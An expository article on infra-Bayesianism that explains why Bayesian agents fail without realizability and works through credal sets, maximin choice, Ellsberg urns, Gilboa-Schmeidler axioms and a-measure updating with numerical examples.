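# Infra-Bayesian maximin reasoning as a model of cautious agency

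## Why a Bayesian agent can fail when the truth is not among its hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision for agents that cannot describe their world completely. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent treats each hypothesis as a full probabilistic description of its world. An infra-Bayesian agent may hold hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed, and it picks the course of action with the best worst-case expected result under them. The theory starts from a weakness that Bayesian agents have when none of their hypotheses is true.

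### The Bayesian agent

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. An agent and an environment take turns: the agent picks an action and the environment returns an observation. The record of these turns is the history. Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation for every history and action. A policy is the agent's own rule for choosing an action after every history. A utility function scores histories, and the agent wants a high score. (Much of the literature works with losses instead, which only flips the sign.)

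A Bayesian agent starts with a class of hypotheses, each an environment, and a prior, which is a set of weights on the hypotheses that sum to one. After an observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one again, which gives the posterior. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, averaged over the hypotheses using their current weights.

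Theorists judge such an agent by its regret, which is the expected utility of the best policy for the actual environment minus that of the policy the agent follows. The agent is thus compared with one that knew the environment from the start. A learner cannot match that agent in the first rounds, but a good learner loses less and less per round as it gathers evidence, provided no early mistake is irreversible.

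### Realizability

Guarantees of this kind usually assume realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. For a countable class of hypotheses, it is enough that the prior gives the true environment positive weight. Brittany Gelb's 2025 essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites Blackwell and Dubins's classic merging-of-opinions theorem, which shows that under realizability, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the path that its own policy takes. The agent may stay wrong about what would have happened under another policy.

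Data can correct a badly weighted prior but not a missing hypothesis, because Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its weight, and a weight of zero stays zero. Similarly, according to the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a wrong model is more troublesome than a wrong prior in finite parametric settings, since the prior's influence fades as the sample grows.

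*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to examine whether a real agent can satisfy the assumption. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it and cannot store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about the whole. The paper's formal model of Alexei is AIXI, an idealized agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, and its guarantees depend on its being outside the class of things it reasons about.

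The argument from size alone is not conclusive, because a program can contain a complete description of itself, and a regular enough world might compress into a small part of itself. Kosoy gave two further arguments in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. First, an agent that received a perfect prediction of its own next action could do the opposite. Second, an agent must compute with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be computationally simpler than the agent, and the agent therefore does not fit into its own hypothesis class.

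The same difficulty arises when the environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains this with a game between Alice and Bob, in which each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in that class may itself lie outside it, in which case at least one player faces an opponent they never considered. Finding a natural class that also contains the strategies that learn to do well against it is known as the grain-of-truth problem, which remains open despite partial progress.

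One reader of Gelb's essay doubted that learning requires the ability to simulate the truth. Suppose an agent must learn whether each graph is labelled with the size of its largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group of points with no connections between them. Both functions are infeasible to compute in general, but the agent can tell them apart by asking for the label of a single graph in which every point connects to every other. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted the example but called such cases contrived, arguing that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the actual universe. That seems right in practice, and the motivation for infra-Bayesianism requires only this practical claim.

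### Two coins and an alternating sequence

For example, an agent earns one point whenever it correctly guesses the next bit of a sequence. It considers only two hypotheses, each with prior probability one half: the bits are independent flips of a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.1, or of a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.9. The actual sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever.

Before the first bit, the agent's probability for a 1 is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, so it breaks the tie at random. A 0 arrives. The 0.1-coin gave that result a probability of 0.9 and the 0.9-coin gave it 0.1, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of a 1 on the next flip is now

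0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The agent guesses 0, but the next observation is a 1. This 1 favours the second coin exactly as much as the previous 0 favoured the first, so the weights return to one half each and the cycle repeats. On average, the agent gets half of the 0s right and none of the 1s, so a quarter of its guesses are correct. Guessing by tossing a fair coin would get half right.

More data do not help, because the evidence from the two bits in each pair cancels out. The agent's regret grows by three quarters of a point per round without limit. If the sequence had come from the 0.9-coin, the agent's total expected regret over an endless run would have been about 0.6 of a point.

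The failure can also occur when the data are random. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyse an agent that watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of a 1 is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, yet at any given time there is a probability of at least 0.32 that the posterior puts almost all its weight on one of them. Each 1 in excess of the number of zeros multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 hypothesis by four. An agent that starts with even odds and sees 55 ones and 45 zeros, an ordinary result for a fair coin, therefore favours that hypothesis by about a million to one. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior can alternate between them forever.

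Two coins make a narrow class of hypotheses, and widening it helps in some cases but not all. Gelb considers an agent that starts with every possible bias equally likely. It then forecasts by Laplace's rule, under which the probability of heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. On an alternating sequence, this forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but does no harm. On a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, it never settles. At the end of each block, the agent gives a probability near two thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next block, and it corrects itself more slowly each time.

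Richer models can fail too. Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments tested regression with many candidate models, including a simple one that represented the true regression function. All the models assumed that noise is the same everywhere, but about half of the data points had no noise. The posterior moved towards increasingly complex models, and up to about a hundred data points the average prediction error was roughly three times that of the best available model. Their remedy stays close to Bayesian updating but weakens the effect of each observation by an exponent that the method learns from the data. They say further study is needed to determine whether such failures occur in real-world data.

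Low regret on a broad class of hypotheses does not protect an agent outside that class either. The 2023 review post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a policy for an agent whose hypotheses all make each observation depend, with fixed probabilities, only on the latest action. One action is always worse than the other. The policy takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate perfectly, and switches permanently to the good one at the first deviation. Under every hypothesis in the class, the alternation soon breaks, so the policy is expected to take the bad action for only a couple of rounds and counts as an excellent learner. In an environment that really alternates, it takes the bad action forever. The example is contrived, as its author admits, but it shows that good performance inside a class does not automatically carry over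 outside it.

A predictor can exploit a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses exclude the truth. In Gelb's example, a powerful predictor called Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob may decline to bet; if he bets, he wins $1.10 when right and loses $1 when wrong. Under any single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, either yes or no has at least an even chance of being right, so Bob expects to gain at least five cents by betting. But Omega foresees how Bob would answer both questions and asks one he would get wrong, if there is one. Bob would be right on both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average, unless he is willing to believe that his own answer changes the facts.

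### Hypotheses about part of the world

Bob could have admitted that he has no basis for assigning a probability to which question Omega chooses. Uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty by whether there are grounds for choosing a prior. A fair coin is uncertain in the ordinary sense, and a 50–50 forecast is a definite claim about it that long-run frequencies can contradict.

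Infra-Bayesianism builds this distinction into the hypotheses themselves. For example, the claim that every second bit of a sequence is 1 fixes half of the sequence and leaves the rest open. The rest may be random, or follow a rule too complicated for the agent to compute. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every second bit is 1, rather than a single distribution. On the alternating sequence above, an agent that relied on this claim alone would get every second guess right, whatever it guessed for the other bits.

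Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy for AXRP, asked why a Bayesian could not average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave unspecified. Since an agent can only compute with simple distributions, she said, a Bayesian has a "dogmatic belief" that the world is simple.

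Filling the gaps in a hypothesis with fair coins can lead a Bayesian agent to reject a correct claim. Suppose the sequence repeats 0, 0, 1. One hypothesis correctly predicts with certainty that every third bit is 1 but, with no information about the other two, treats them as fair coins. A rival predicts with certainty that the first two bits are 0 and gives the third only a 0.4 chance of being 1. For each block of three, the first hypothesis has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and the rival has 0.4. A Bayesian agent that starts with equal weights therefore comes to favour the rival, and it guesses the third bit wrong in every block from the second onwards. A hypothesis that made the same claim about the third bit but left the first two open would contain a distribution that fits the sequence perfectly.

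The usual response in learning theory to a missing true hypothesis is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and promises only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. Such guarantees exist for simple prediction problems, but Kosoy and Pathak report that in reinforcement learning they usually require an impractical amount of data. Infra-Bayesianism assumes more than the agnostic approach but less than full realizability. It requires some hypothesis to be true, but that hypothesis may describe the environment incompletely. If none of the agent's partial hypotheses is true, the theory offers no guarantee.

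### Where the framework came from

Models that use sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* traces their history. Kosoy told Filan that she borrowed the basic concept, which she knew only in general terms when she began. She and Appel added the link to reinforcement learning and a generalization of the sets that makes consistent updating possible.

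Kosoy, a mathematician, came to the problem through her learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme to find provable guarantees about how advanced AI systems behave. Such guarantees are of little use if they hold only when the system's model of the world is exactly right. Her early posts on "incomplete models" dealt with predicting sequences. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out to write them up briefly, found that the mathematics did not quite work, and spent five months with Kosoy developing a replacement. In the *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), he credits her with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and himself with the writing and the detailed proofs.

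That post now opens with a warning that the sequence is no longer recommended as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and its exposition was not designed for teaching, although it contains some results found nowhere else. The recommended alternative is Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part exposition that she began in 2025. It builds up from ordinary reinforcement learning and mostly uses the simplest kind of hypothesis, a closed convex set of probability distributions.

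A hypothesis with gaps is not enough to determine what an agent should do, because an action may be best under some ways of filling the gaps and terrible under others. Kosoy and Appel's agents judge each policy by the way of filling the gaps that is least favourable to it. This resembles caution, but an agent may also expect the worst because it fears the wrong things or because someone else drew up its list of possibilities. It is therefore unclear whether worst-case choice over partial hypotheses is a good formal account of caution.

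## Choosing the best worst case over a set of distributions

Kosoy and Appel's decision rule is easiest to state for a single choice. An agent picks an action a without knowing the state b of the world, and receives a reward r(a, b). Their agent has a set of probability distributions over the states, where a Bayesian agent would have only one, and it has no view about which distributions in the set are more likely.

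### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. If P and Q are in the set, so is the distribution that follows P with probability 0.3 and Q with probability 0.7. Closed means that the set contains the limit of any converging sequence of its members. If there are only two states, such as rain and no rain, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as a chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.7.

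The lower expectation of a quantity f over a credal set K is the smallest expected value that f has under any member of K:

L(f) = min { E_P[f] : P in K }.

The maximin rule tells the agent to choose the action whose reward has the highest lower expectation:

choose a to maximize min { E_P[r(a, b)] : P in K }.

The founding post by Diffractor and Vanessa applies the same rule to whole policies and calls the imagined adversary who picks the worst member of the set "Murphy". Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that the mathematics is that of a two-player zero-sum game. Unlike the opponent in a real game, Murphy only represents the agent's aversion to the part of its uncertainty that it cannot quantify.

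*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that expected utility and complete ignorance are the two extreme cases. If K has a single member, the rule is ordinary expected-utility maximization. If K contains every distribution, the lower expectation of an action is its worst possible outcome, since Murphy can make that outcome certain. The paper also interprets a lower expectation as a price. The agent will pay anything below L(f) for a ticket that pays f. By the same reasoning, it will sell the ticket for anything above −L(−f), which is the largest expected value of f over K. At prices in between, it neither buys nor sells.

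The lower expectation is also a guarantee, because the action earns at least that much on average if the true distribution belongs to K. An agent that judged actions by their best case would have no such guarantee.

Requiring K to be closed and convex does not change any lower expectation. The expected value of a reward under a mixture of P and Q is the same mixture of its expected values under P and Q, so it cannot be less than the smaller of the two, and adding mixtures to a set cannot reduce the lower expectation. Adding limits also leaves the lower expectation unchanged, but ensures that some distribution in the set attains it. Kosoy concludes that one might as well work with closed convex sets.

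The mixtures have to cover everything the reward depends on. Suppose the chance that a coin lands heads is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, and a bet pays 1 if two tosses match. The worst case is an expected payoff of (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625, and picking one of these biased coins at random and tossing it twice cannot give less. A fair coin would give 0.5, but it matches a mixture of these coins only on a single toss, not on two. Mixing each toss separately would let in the fair coin and therefore change the agent's decisions. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses avoid this problem because their distributions are over whole histories.

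### The two urns

The standard case for sets of distributions comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second urn also holds 100 balls, all red or black, but the subject doesn't know how many are red. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is that colour. Most people are indifferent between the colours in either urn, but they prefer betting on the first urn to betting on the second.

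No prior explains this pattern. If the subject gives red a probability q in the unknown urn, the two bets on that urn are worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars. These add up to 100, so they cannot both be less than 50. This argument assumes that the subject values money linearly, but a similar one works without that assumption. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that the subject has too little information to form a single prior, so considers several and judges each bet by the prior least favourable to that bet.

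Suppose the credal set for the unknown urn puts the chance of red between 0.3 and 0.7. Kosoy's formula values a bet at 100 times the lowest probability of winning. A bet on red is therefore worth 100 × 0.3 = 30 dollars. The lowest probability of black is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so a bet on black is also worth 30. For the known urn, the set has one member and each bet is worth 50. Murphy uses a different distribution against each colour, which is why the values of the two bets on the unknown urn can add up to only 60.

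The agent can do better by tossing a fair coin and betting on red after heads and on black after tails. If the chance of red is p, its expected winnings are

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50,

whatever p is. The coin has removed the agent's exposure to the unknown composition of the urn. A Bayesian never needs to randomize in this way, because some single action always does at least as well as any random choice among actions.

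The coin helps only if Murphy cannot see how it lands. If someone fills the urn after watching the toss, the chance of red may be 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, and the bet is worth 30 again. We can represent the difference formally by including the coin in the state of the world. A credal set in which the ball's colour is independent of the coin gives 50, while one that allows the chance of red to vary with the toss gives 30. The difference matters for an agent whose environment might read or influence its random number generator.

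Bob, who faced the predictor Omega in the previous section, is in the same position. Under the maximin rule, he should decline the bet if Omega can predict everything he does, including the result of any coin he tosses. If he has a coin that Omega cannot predict, he should toss it to choose his answer, which gains him five cents on average.

### The least favourable distribution

A Bayesian who thought that red and black were equally likely would also expect $50 from the coin toss. This is an instance of a general result. Let x be a randomized action, meaning a choice of probabilities for the available actions, and let u(x, P) be its expected reward under P. When the agent can randomize out of Murphy's sight, and under mild conditions that hold in all these examples, the minimax theorem says that

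max over x of min over P of u(x, P) = min over P of max over x of u(x, P).

The left side is the most the agent can guarantee without knowing P. On the right side, the agent learns P before acting, but Murphy has chosen P to minimise what the best response earns. A distribution that achieves this minimum is called least favourable.

Let v be the common value, x* a maximin choice and P* a least favourable distribution. By definition, x* earns at least v under every distribution in K, including P*. The best response to P* earns v, so no action earns more than v under P*. So x* earns exactly v under P* and is a best response to it. Every randomized maximin choice is therefore one that some Bayesian with a prior in K could have made.

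The two agents can still choose differently. In the two-urn case, the least favourable chance of red is one half, which makes betting on red alone as good as tossing the coin, so a Bayesian might do either. But only the coin toss protects the agent if the true chance of red is 0.3.

The least favourable distribution also changes with the decision problem. Suppose the bet on black now pays $200, while red still pays $100. Betting only on black guarantees an average of 200 × 0.3 = 60 dollars. The agent does better by betting on red with probability 2/3 and on black with probability 1/3, which earns about $66.70 on average for any chance of red. The least favourable chance of red is now 2/3, where the two bets are equally good. If black pays $400, the least favourable chance moves to 0.7, at the edge of the set, and the agent bets only on black, which guarantees an average of $120. The agent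 has the same information about the urn in all three problems, but a Bayesian who wanted to copy its choices would need a different prior for each.

Without private randomization, even this connection with Bayesian choice can fail. Suppose the agent can bet $100 on red, bet $100 on black or take $40 for certain, and Murphy sees any coin the agent tosses. Each bet has a lower expectation of $30, so the agent takes the $40. Yet for every possible chance of red, at least one of the bets has an expected value of $50 or more, so no distribution in the set makes the $40 the best option. A Bayesian will object that the agent gives up at least $10 in expectation. The reply is that the agent does not know which bet is better and cannot choose between them in a way that Murphy cannot foresee. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether anything in the agent's actual environment could respond to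 its coin as Murphy does.

### Which Bayesian axiom the rule gives up

The maximin rule can also be derived from conditions on preferences, as expected utility can. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, the agent chooses between acts. An act assigns to each state of the world a lottery with known odds. To mix two acts in some proportion is to let a random device with that proportion decide, in every state, which act's lottery the agent plays. Their six axioms are:

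- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts in the same proportion with a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
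- Monotonicity: if f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions, the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The sixth axiom makes the set unique. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the same axioms in the 1989 journal version.

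Certainty-independence weakens the Bayesian independence axiom, which requires preferences to survive mixing with any act, by requiring this only for constant acts. The urns show why the full axiom is too strong for a cautious agent. Take an agent that is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in the unknown urn, and mix each bet half and half with the bet on black. The first mixture is the coin toss between the colours, worth $50. The second is the bet on black, worth $30. Independence would require indifference between the two mixtures, but the agent prefers the first because the bets on red and black hedge each other. A constant act provides no hedge, so mixing either bet half and half with a sure $40 gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 35 dollars, and the agent remains indifferent.

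Maximin choice differs from Bayesian choice only in that the agent can gain by hedging. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) states that the set contains a single distribution exactly when the agent never gains by mixing two acts between which it is indifferent. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof also relies on hedging. They show that the value of a sum of two reward schedules is at least the sum of their separate values, and that the excess is the gain from hedging. They then use a separation theorem from convex geometry to show that any valuation with this property and a few others must be a minimum of expected values over a set of distributions.

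*Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill 2018) describes the same concession in terms of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a preference between two acts should not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. Maximin gives up this principle but still lets the agent compare any two acts. The rival unanimity rule keeps the principle but cannot compare every pair, because it ranks one act above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. Few people dispute the rankings it gives, but it often gives none. For example, a bet on red from the unknown urn is worth between $30 and $70, so the rule cannot rank it against a bet worth $50 from the known urn. An agent that has to act needs some further principle, and maximin is one candidate.

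The rule's caution comes from the axiom of uncertainty aversion, which is open to dispute. Hill reports that people tend to prefer the unknown urn if the balls can have ten colours instead of two. If that preference is reasonable, rationality does not require uncertainty aversion. Leonid Hurwicz's more permissive rule drops the axiom and takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Critics also argue that any departure from Bayesian choice causes problems when an agent makes a sequence of decisions, but this objection mainly concerns how the agent updates.

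The theorem derives a set of distributions from an agent's preferences but does not specify which set the agent ought to have. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second reading, in which the set contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. The axioms then support the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for cases where a prior does not exist or is unknown. Infra-Bayesianism is closer to this second reading, because its sets represent claims about the world that may be true or false, and the agent's choices follow from them.

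### Risk aversion, minimax regret and smooth ambiguity

Other rules lead an agent to turn down some gambles too. To compare them, let the agent choose between a sure $40 and a bet that pays $100 if it draws a red ball. It makes this choice once for each urn and cannot randomize.

| Rule | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money, with a prior of one half | Bet | Bet |
| Expected utility with square-root utility, with a prior of one half | Take $40 | Take $40 |
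| Maximin | Bet | Take $40 |
| Minimax regret | Bet | Bet |
| Smooth ambiguity, with the numbers given below | Bet | Bet |

A risk-averse agent dislikes variation in its winnings even when it knows the odds. If its utility is the square root of the money it receives, a one-half chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as a sure $25. It therefore takes the $40 over a bet on either urn if it thinks red has an even chance in each. The maximin agent in the table values the bet on the known urn at its full expected value and is cautious only when it doesn't know the odds. An agent can have both attitudes. With square-root utility and the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, its worst-case expected utility for the bet on the unknown urn is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it values that bet at $9.

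The two attitudes also affect how much an agent stakes. Suppose an event has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent may bet any part of its wealth on it at even odds. Each dollar staked gains at least 20 cents on average, so a maximin agent with linear utility stakes everything. A Bayesian with logarithmic utility who put the probability at 0.6 would stake a fifth of its wealth. Maximin over a credal set therefore doesn't protect against ruin at known odds unless the utility function penalizes ruin heavily enough.

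Under Savage's minimax regret rule, the agent works out how far each action falls short of the best available action under each distribution, then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the unknown urn, the largest shortfall from taking the $40 is $30, which occurs if the chance of red is 0.7. The largest shortfall from betting is $10, which occurs if the chance is 0.3. Savage's rule therefore recommends the bet, which maximin rejects. Gilboa and Schmeidler explicitly state that their axioms support Wald's criterion and not Savage's. Infra-Bayesian theorems bound a different kind of regret, which measures how well an agent learns and is not part of its decision rule.

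Smooth ambiguity models put a second probability distribution on the distributions. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed the best-known version in 2005. In Hill's notation, the agent maximizes the average of φ(EU_p) over the possible distributions p, where EU_p is the expected utility of the act under p, and φ is a function that bends downwards if the agent dislikes uncertainty about p. Suppose that chances of 0.3 and 0.7 for red are equally likely and φ is the square root. The bet on red then scores 0.5 × √30 + 0.5 × √70 ≈ 6.92, which makes it worth about $48. With a straight φ it would be worth $50, and as φ bends more sharply its value falls towards $30, which is the maximin agent's value because that agent treats the worst odds as certain.

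The smooth model has the clear advantage that it can represent the agent's beliefs with the second-order distribution and its dislike of uncertainty separately with φ. Under maximin, as Hill explains, a single set represents both, so a wide set may mean that the agent knows little or that it is very cautious. But to separate the two, the smooth model needs a probability for every candidate distribution, and an agent with Knightian uncertainty has no such probabilities.

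### A prior over imprecise hypotheses

Hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism are imprecise. Each one assigns to every action or policy a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in that set.

Kosoy gives the example of an algorithm that sets the traffic lights in a small city. One road leads from a residential district to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. A hypothesis specifies the average number of trips on the crossing road and the average total number of leisure trips, but not how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema. That split might depend on the weather, the films showing or the light settings themselves. Her formula for waiting times implies that, in the worst case, every leisure driver takes the road with the longer wait. The settings with the best worst case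 therefore make the two waits equal. If one were shorter, the algorithm could give the crossing traffic more green time at that junction without making the worst case for leisure drivers worse. A Bayesian algorithm that expected most people to go to the beach would favour the beach road.

An infra-Bayesian agent may have many such hypotheses, and it can give them prior weights just as a Bayesian does. It evaluates a policy by finding its lower expectation under each hypothesis and averaging the results. With two hypotheses of weights w₁ and w₂, the value of a policy is

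w₁ × (its lower expected utility under hypothesis 1) + w₂ × (its lower expected utility under hypothesis 2).

Consider an agent that can go or wait. Waiting always has an expected utility of 0.5. Hypothesis 1, with weight 0.9, says that the expected utility of going is between 0.6 and 0.8. Hypothesis 2, with weight 0.1, says only that it is between 0 and 1. The value of going is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54,

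so the agent goes. If it had merged the two sets into one and applied maximin to the union, the worst case for going would have been 0, and it would have waited. The second set contains the first, so the merger throws away everything that hypothesis 1 says. With the weights in place, the agent waits only if hypothesis 2 has a weight of more than one sixth.

The agent still applies maximin to a single set. Murphy picks one distribution from each hypothesis, and the prior mixes them with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The expected utility of going then ranges from 0.54 to 0.82, and the agent evaluates going at 0.54. The prior limits Murphy because a disaster that only hypothesis 2 allows can have a probability of at most 0.1 in the mixture.

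A hypothesis under which every action has the same worst case does not affect the choice. Suppose the agent gives a weight of one half to a third hypothesis, under which a catastrophe might reduce the utility of either action to 0, and halves the other two weights. Going is now worth 0.27 and waiting 0.25, so the agent still goes. Maximin over the union of all three sets would value both actions at 0 and so could not choose between them. Infra-Bayesian caution therefore depends on how much the actions' worst cases differ, as well as on how bad they are.

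An agent can assign probabilities to hypotheses without assigning them to the distributions inside each hypothesis. One way to get such a prior is to start with a Bayesian prior over detailed hypotheses, most of them too complex to compute with, and replace each with a simpler claim that it implies. Each claim keeps the weight of the hypothesis it replaces, and the details that the agent cannot handle become Knightian uncertainty. Even if we do not read the weights as degrees of belief, they determine how much the agent will sacrifice under one hypothesis to do well under another.

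Weighted credal sets are enough for choosing a policy in advance, but the full theory uses more general sets, whose elements are called a-measures. Aryal and colleagues emphasize that infra-Bayesianism is more than a direct application of credal sets, because each a-measure combines a probabilistic part with a constant offset. The offset matters once the agent starts to receive observations, since it can include the value of outcomes that an observation has ruled out.

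## Updating beliefs without abandoning the plan

In an environment that responds only to its actions, a Bayesian agent that applies Bayes' rule to each observation never has a reason to depart from the policy that looked best at the start. This property is called dynamic consistency. An agent with a credal set can lose it, and reverse its own plan, if it updates the set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately.

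### An urn with three colours

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent chooses between two acts. Act f pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow, and act g pays 1 if it is black or yellow.

Let q be the chance of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of yellow is then 2/3 − q, so f pays with probability 1 − q. This is lowest when the urn contains no yellow balls, so f guarantees a 1/3 chance of paying. Act g pays with probability 2/3 whatever q is, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. The maximin agent therefore plans to choose g.

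Before committing to an act, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Now f pays only on red and g only on black. Under Bayes' rule, the chance of red becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. Act f therefore guarantees 1/3 and g guarantees 0, so the agent switches to f. The agent still abandons g if it can randomize privately. After the observation, it would toss a coin between the acts, which guarantees 1/2, although before the observation g guaranteed 2/3 and the coin toss only 1/2.

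The reversal occurs because Murphy's worst case for g after the observation is an urn with no black balls. Before the observation, g had a 2/3 chance of paying with that urn, all of it from yellow. Conditioning each distribution separately discards those wins. It also ignores that "not yellow" had only a 1/3 chance with that urn but was certain with an urn containing no yellow balls.

A yellow ball pays 1 under both acts, so an agent that switches to f whenever the ball is not yellow has in effect chosen f from the start. Its guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If it foresaw the switch, it would give up as much as 1/3 to avoid being told anything about the ball. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) point out in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* that information can have negative value for an agent that is not dynamically consistent.

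They also use an urn of this kind to show that the problem goes beyond Bayes' rule. Suppose yellow pays nothing whichever bet the agent makes. A bet on red then guarantees 1/3 and a bet on black guarantees 0, so the agent plans to bet on red. When yellow paid 1, it planned to bet on black. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the two problems are identical, since it can win 1 on red or 1 on black. An agent that considers only what can still happen must treat them alike, so it cannot keep both strict preferences. To follow both plans, it has to remember what yellow would have paid.

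### A-measures and infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel put this memory into the belief itself. An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (m, c). The first part, m, is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale factor λ, so its total weight need not be 1. The second part, c, is a constant that is at least zero. If r is a reward function with values between 0 and 1, the a-measure gives it the value

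m(r) + c = λ × E_μ[r] + c.

The scale reflects how probable the observations so far were under that distribution, and the constant holds the expected reward from branches those observations ruled out. Before any observation, the scale is 1 and the constant is 0, so a credal set is a set of the simplest a-measures.

The lower expectation of r over a set of a-measures is the smallest value that any of them gives it. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain conditions:

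- It is non-empty, closed and convex.
- It is normalized: a reward of 0 everywhere has a lower expectation of 0, and a reward of 1 everywhere has a lower expectation of 1.
- Small changes in the reward function change its lower expectation only slightly.
- It contains every point that could be added without changing any lower expectation.

The last condition ensures that two sets that always lead to the same choices count as the same belief. It also admits pairs whose measure is negative in places, if the constant is large enough to compensate. These extra pairs never affect a decision, because ordinary a-measures always determine the minimum.

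We can also describe an infradistribution without mentioning sets, because Kosoy and Appel prove that its lower expectations determine it completely. A rule that assigns a number to every reward function comes from an infradistribution exactly when it is normalized, continuous and concave, and never falls when rewards rise. Concavity lets the agent gain by hedging, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

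### The update rule

Suppose the agent observes an event E. Let u be the reward that its policy would have earned on the branches E excludes. The infra-Bayesian update has three steps:

1. Restrict each measure m to E, without rescaling it.
2. Add the expected reward from the excluded branches, which is the value of u under the part of m outside E, to the constant c.
3. Renormalize the whole set. Subtract from every constant the lower expectation of getting 0 throughout E, then divide all measures and constants by the difference between the lower expectations of getting 1 and getting 0 throughout E.

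As Aryal and colleagues note, the first two steps map straight lines to straight lines, so it is enough to follow the corners of the set. The set for the urn has two corners, the distribution with no black balls and the one with no yellow balls. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, these corners become the following a-measures.

| | No black balls | No yellow balls |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
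| Weight on black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Constant, from yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Value of f | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 |
| Value of g | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 |

The lower expectation of f is 1/3 and that of g is 2/3, the same as before the update, so the agent stays with g. Renormalization changes nothing here because getting 0 on every remaining branch already has a lower expectation of 0, and getting 1 on every remaining branch has a lower expectation of 1.

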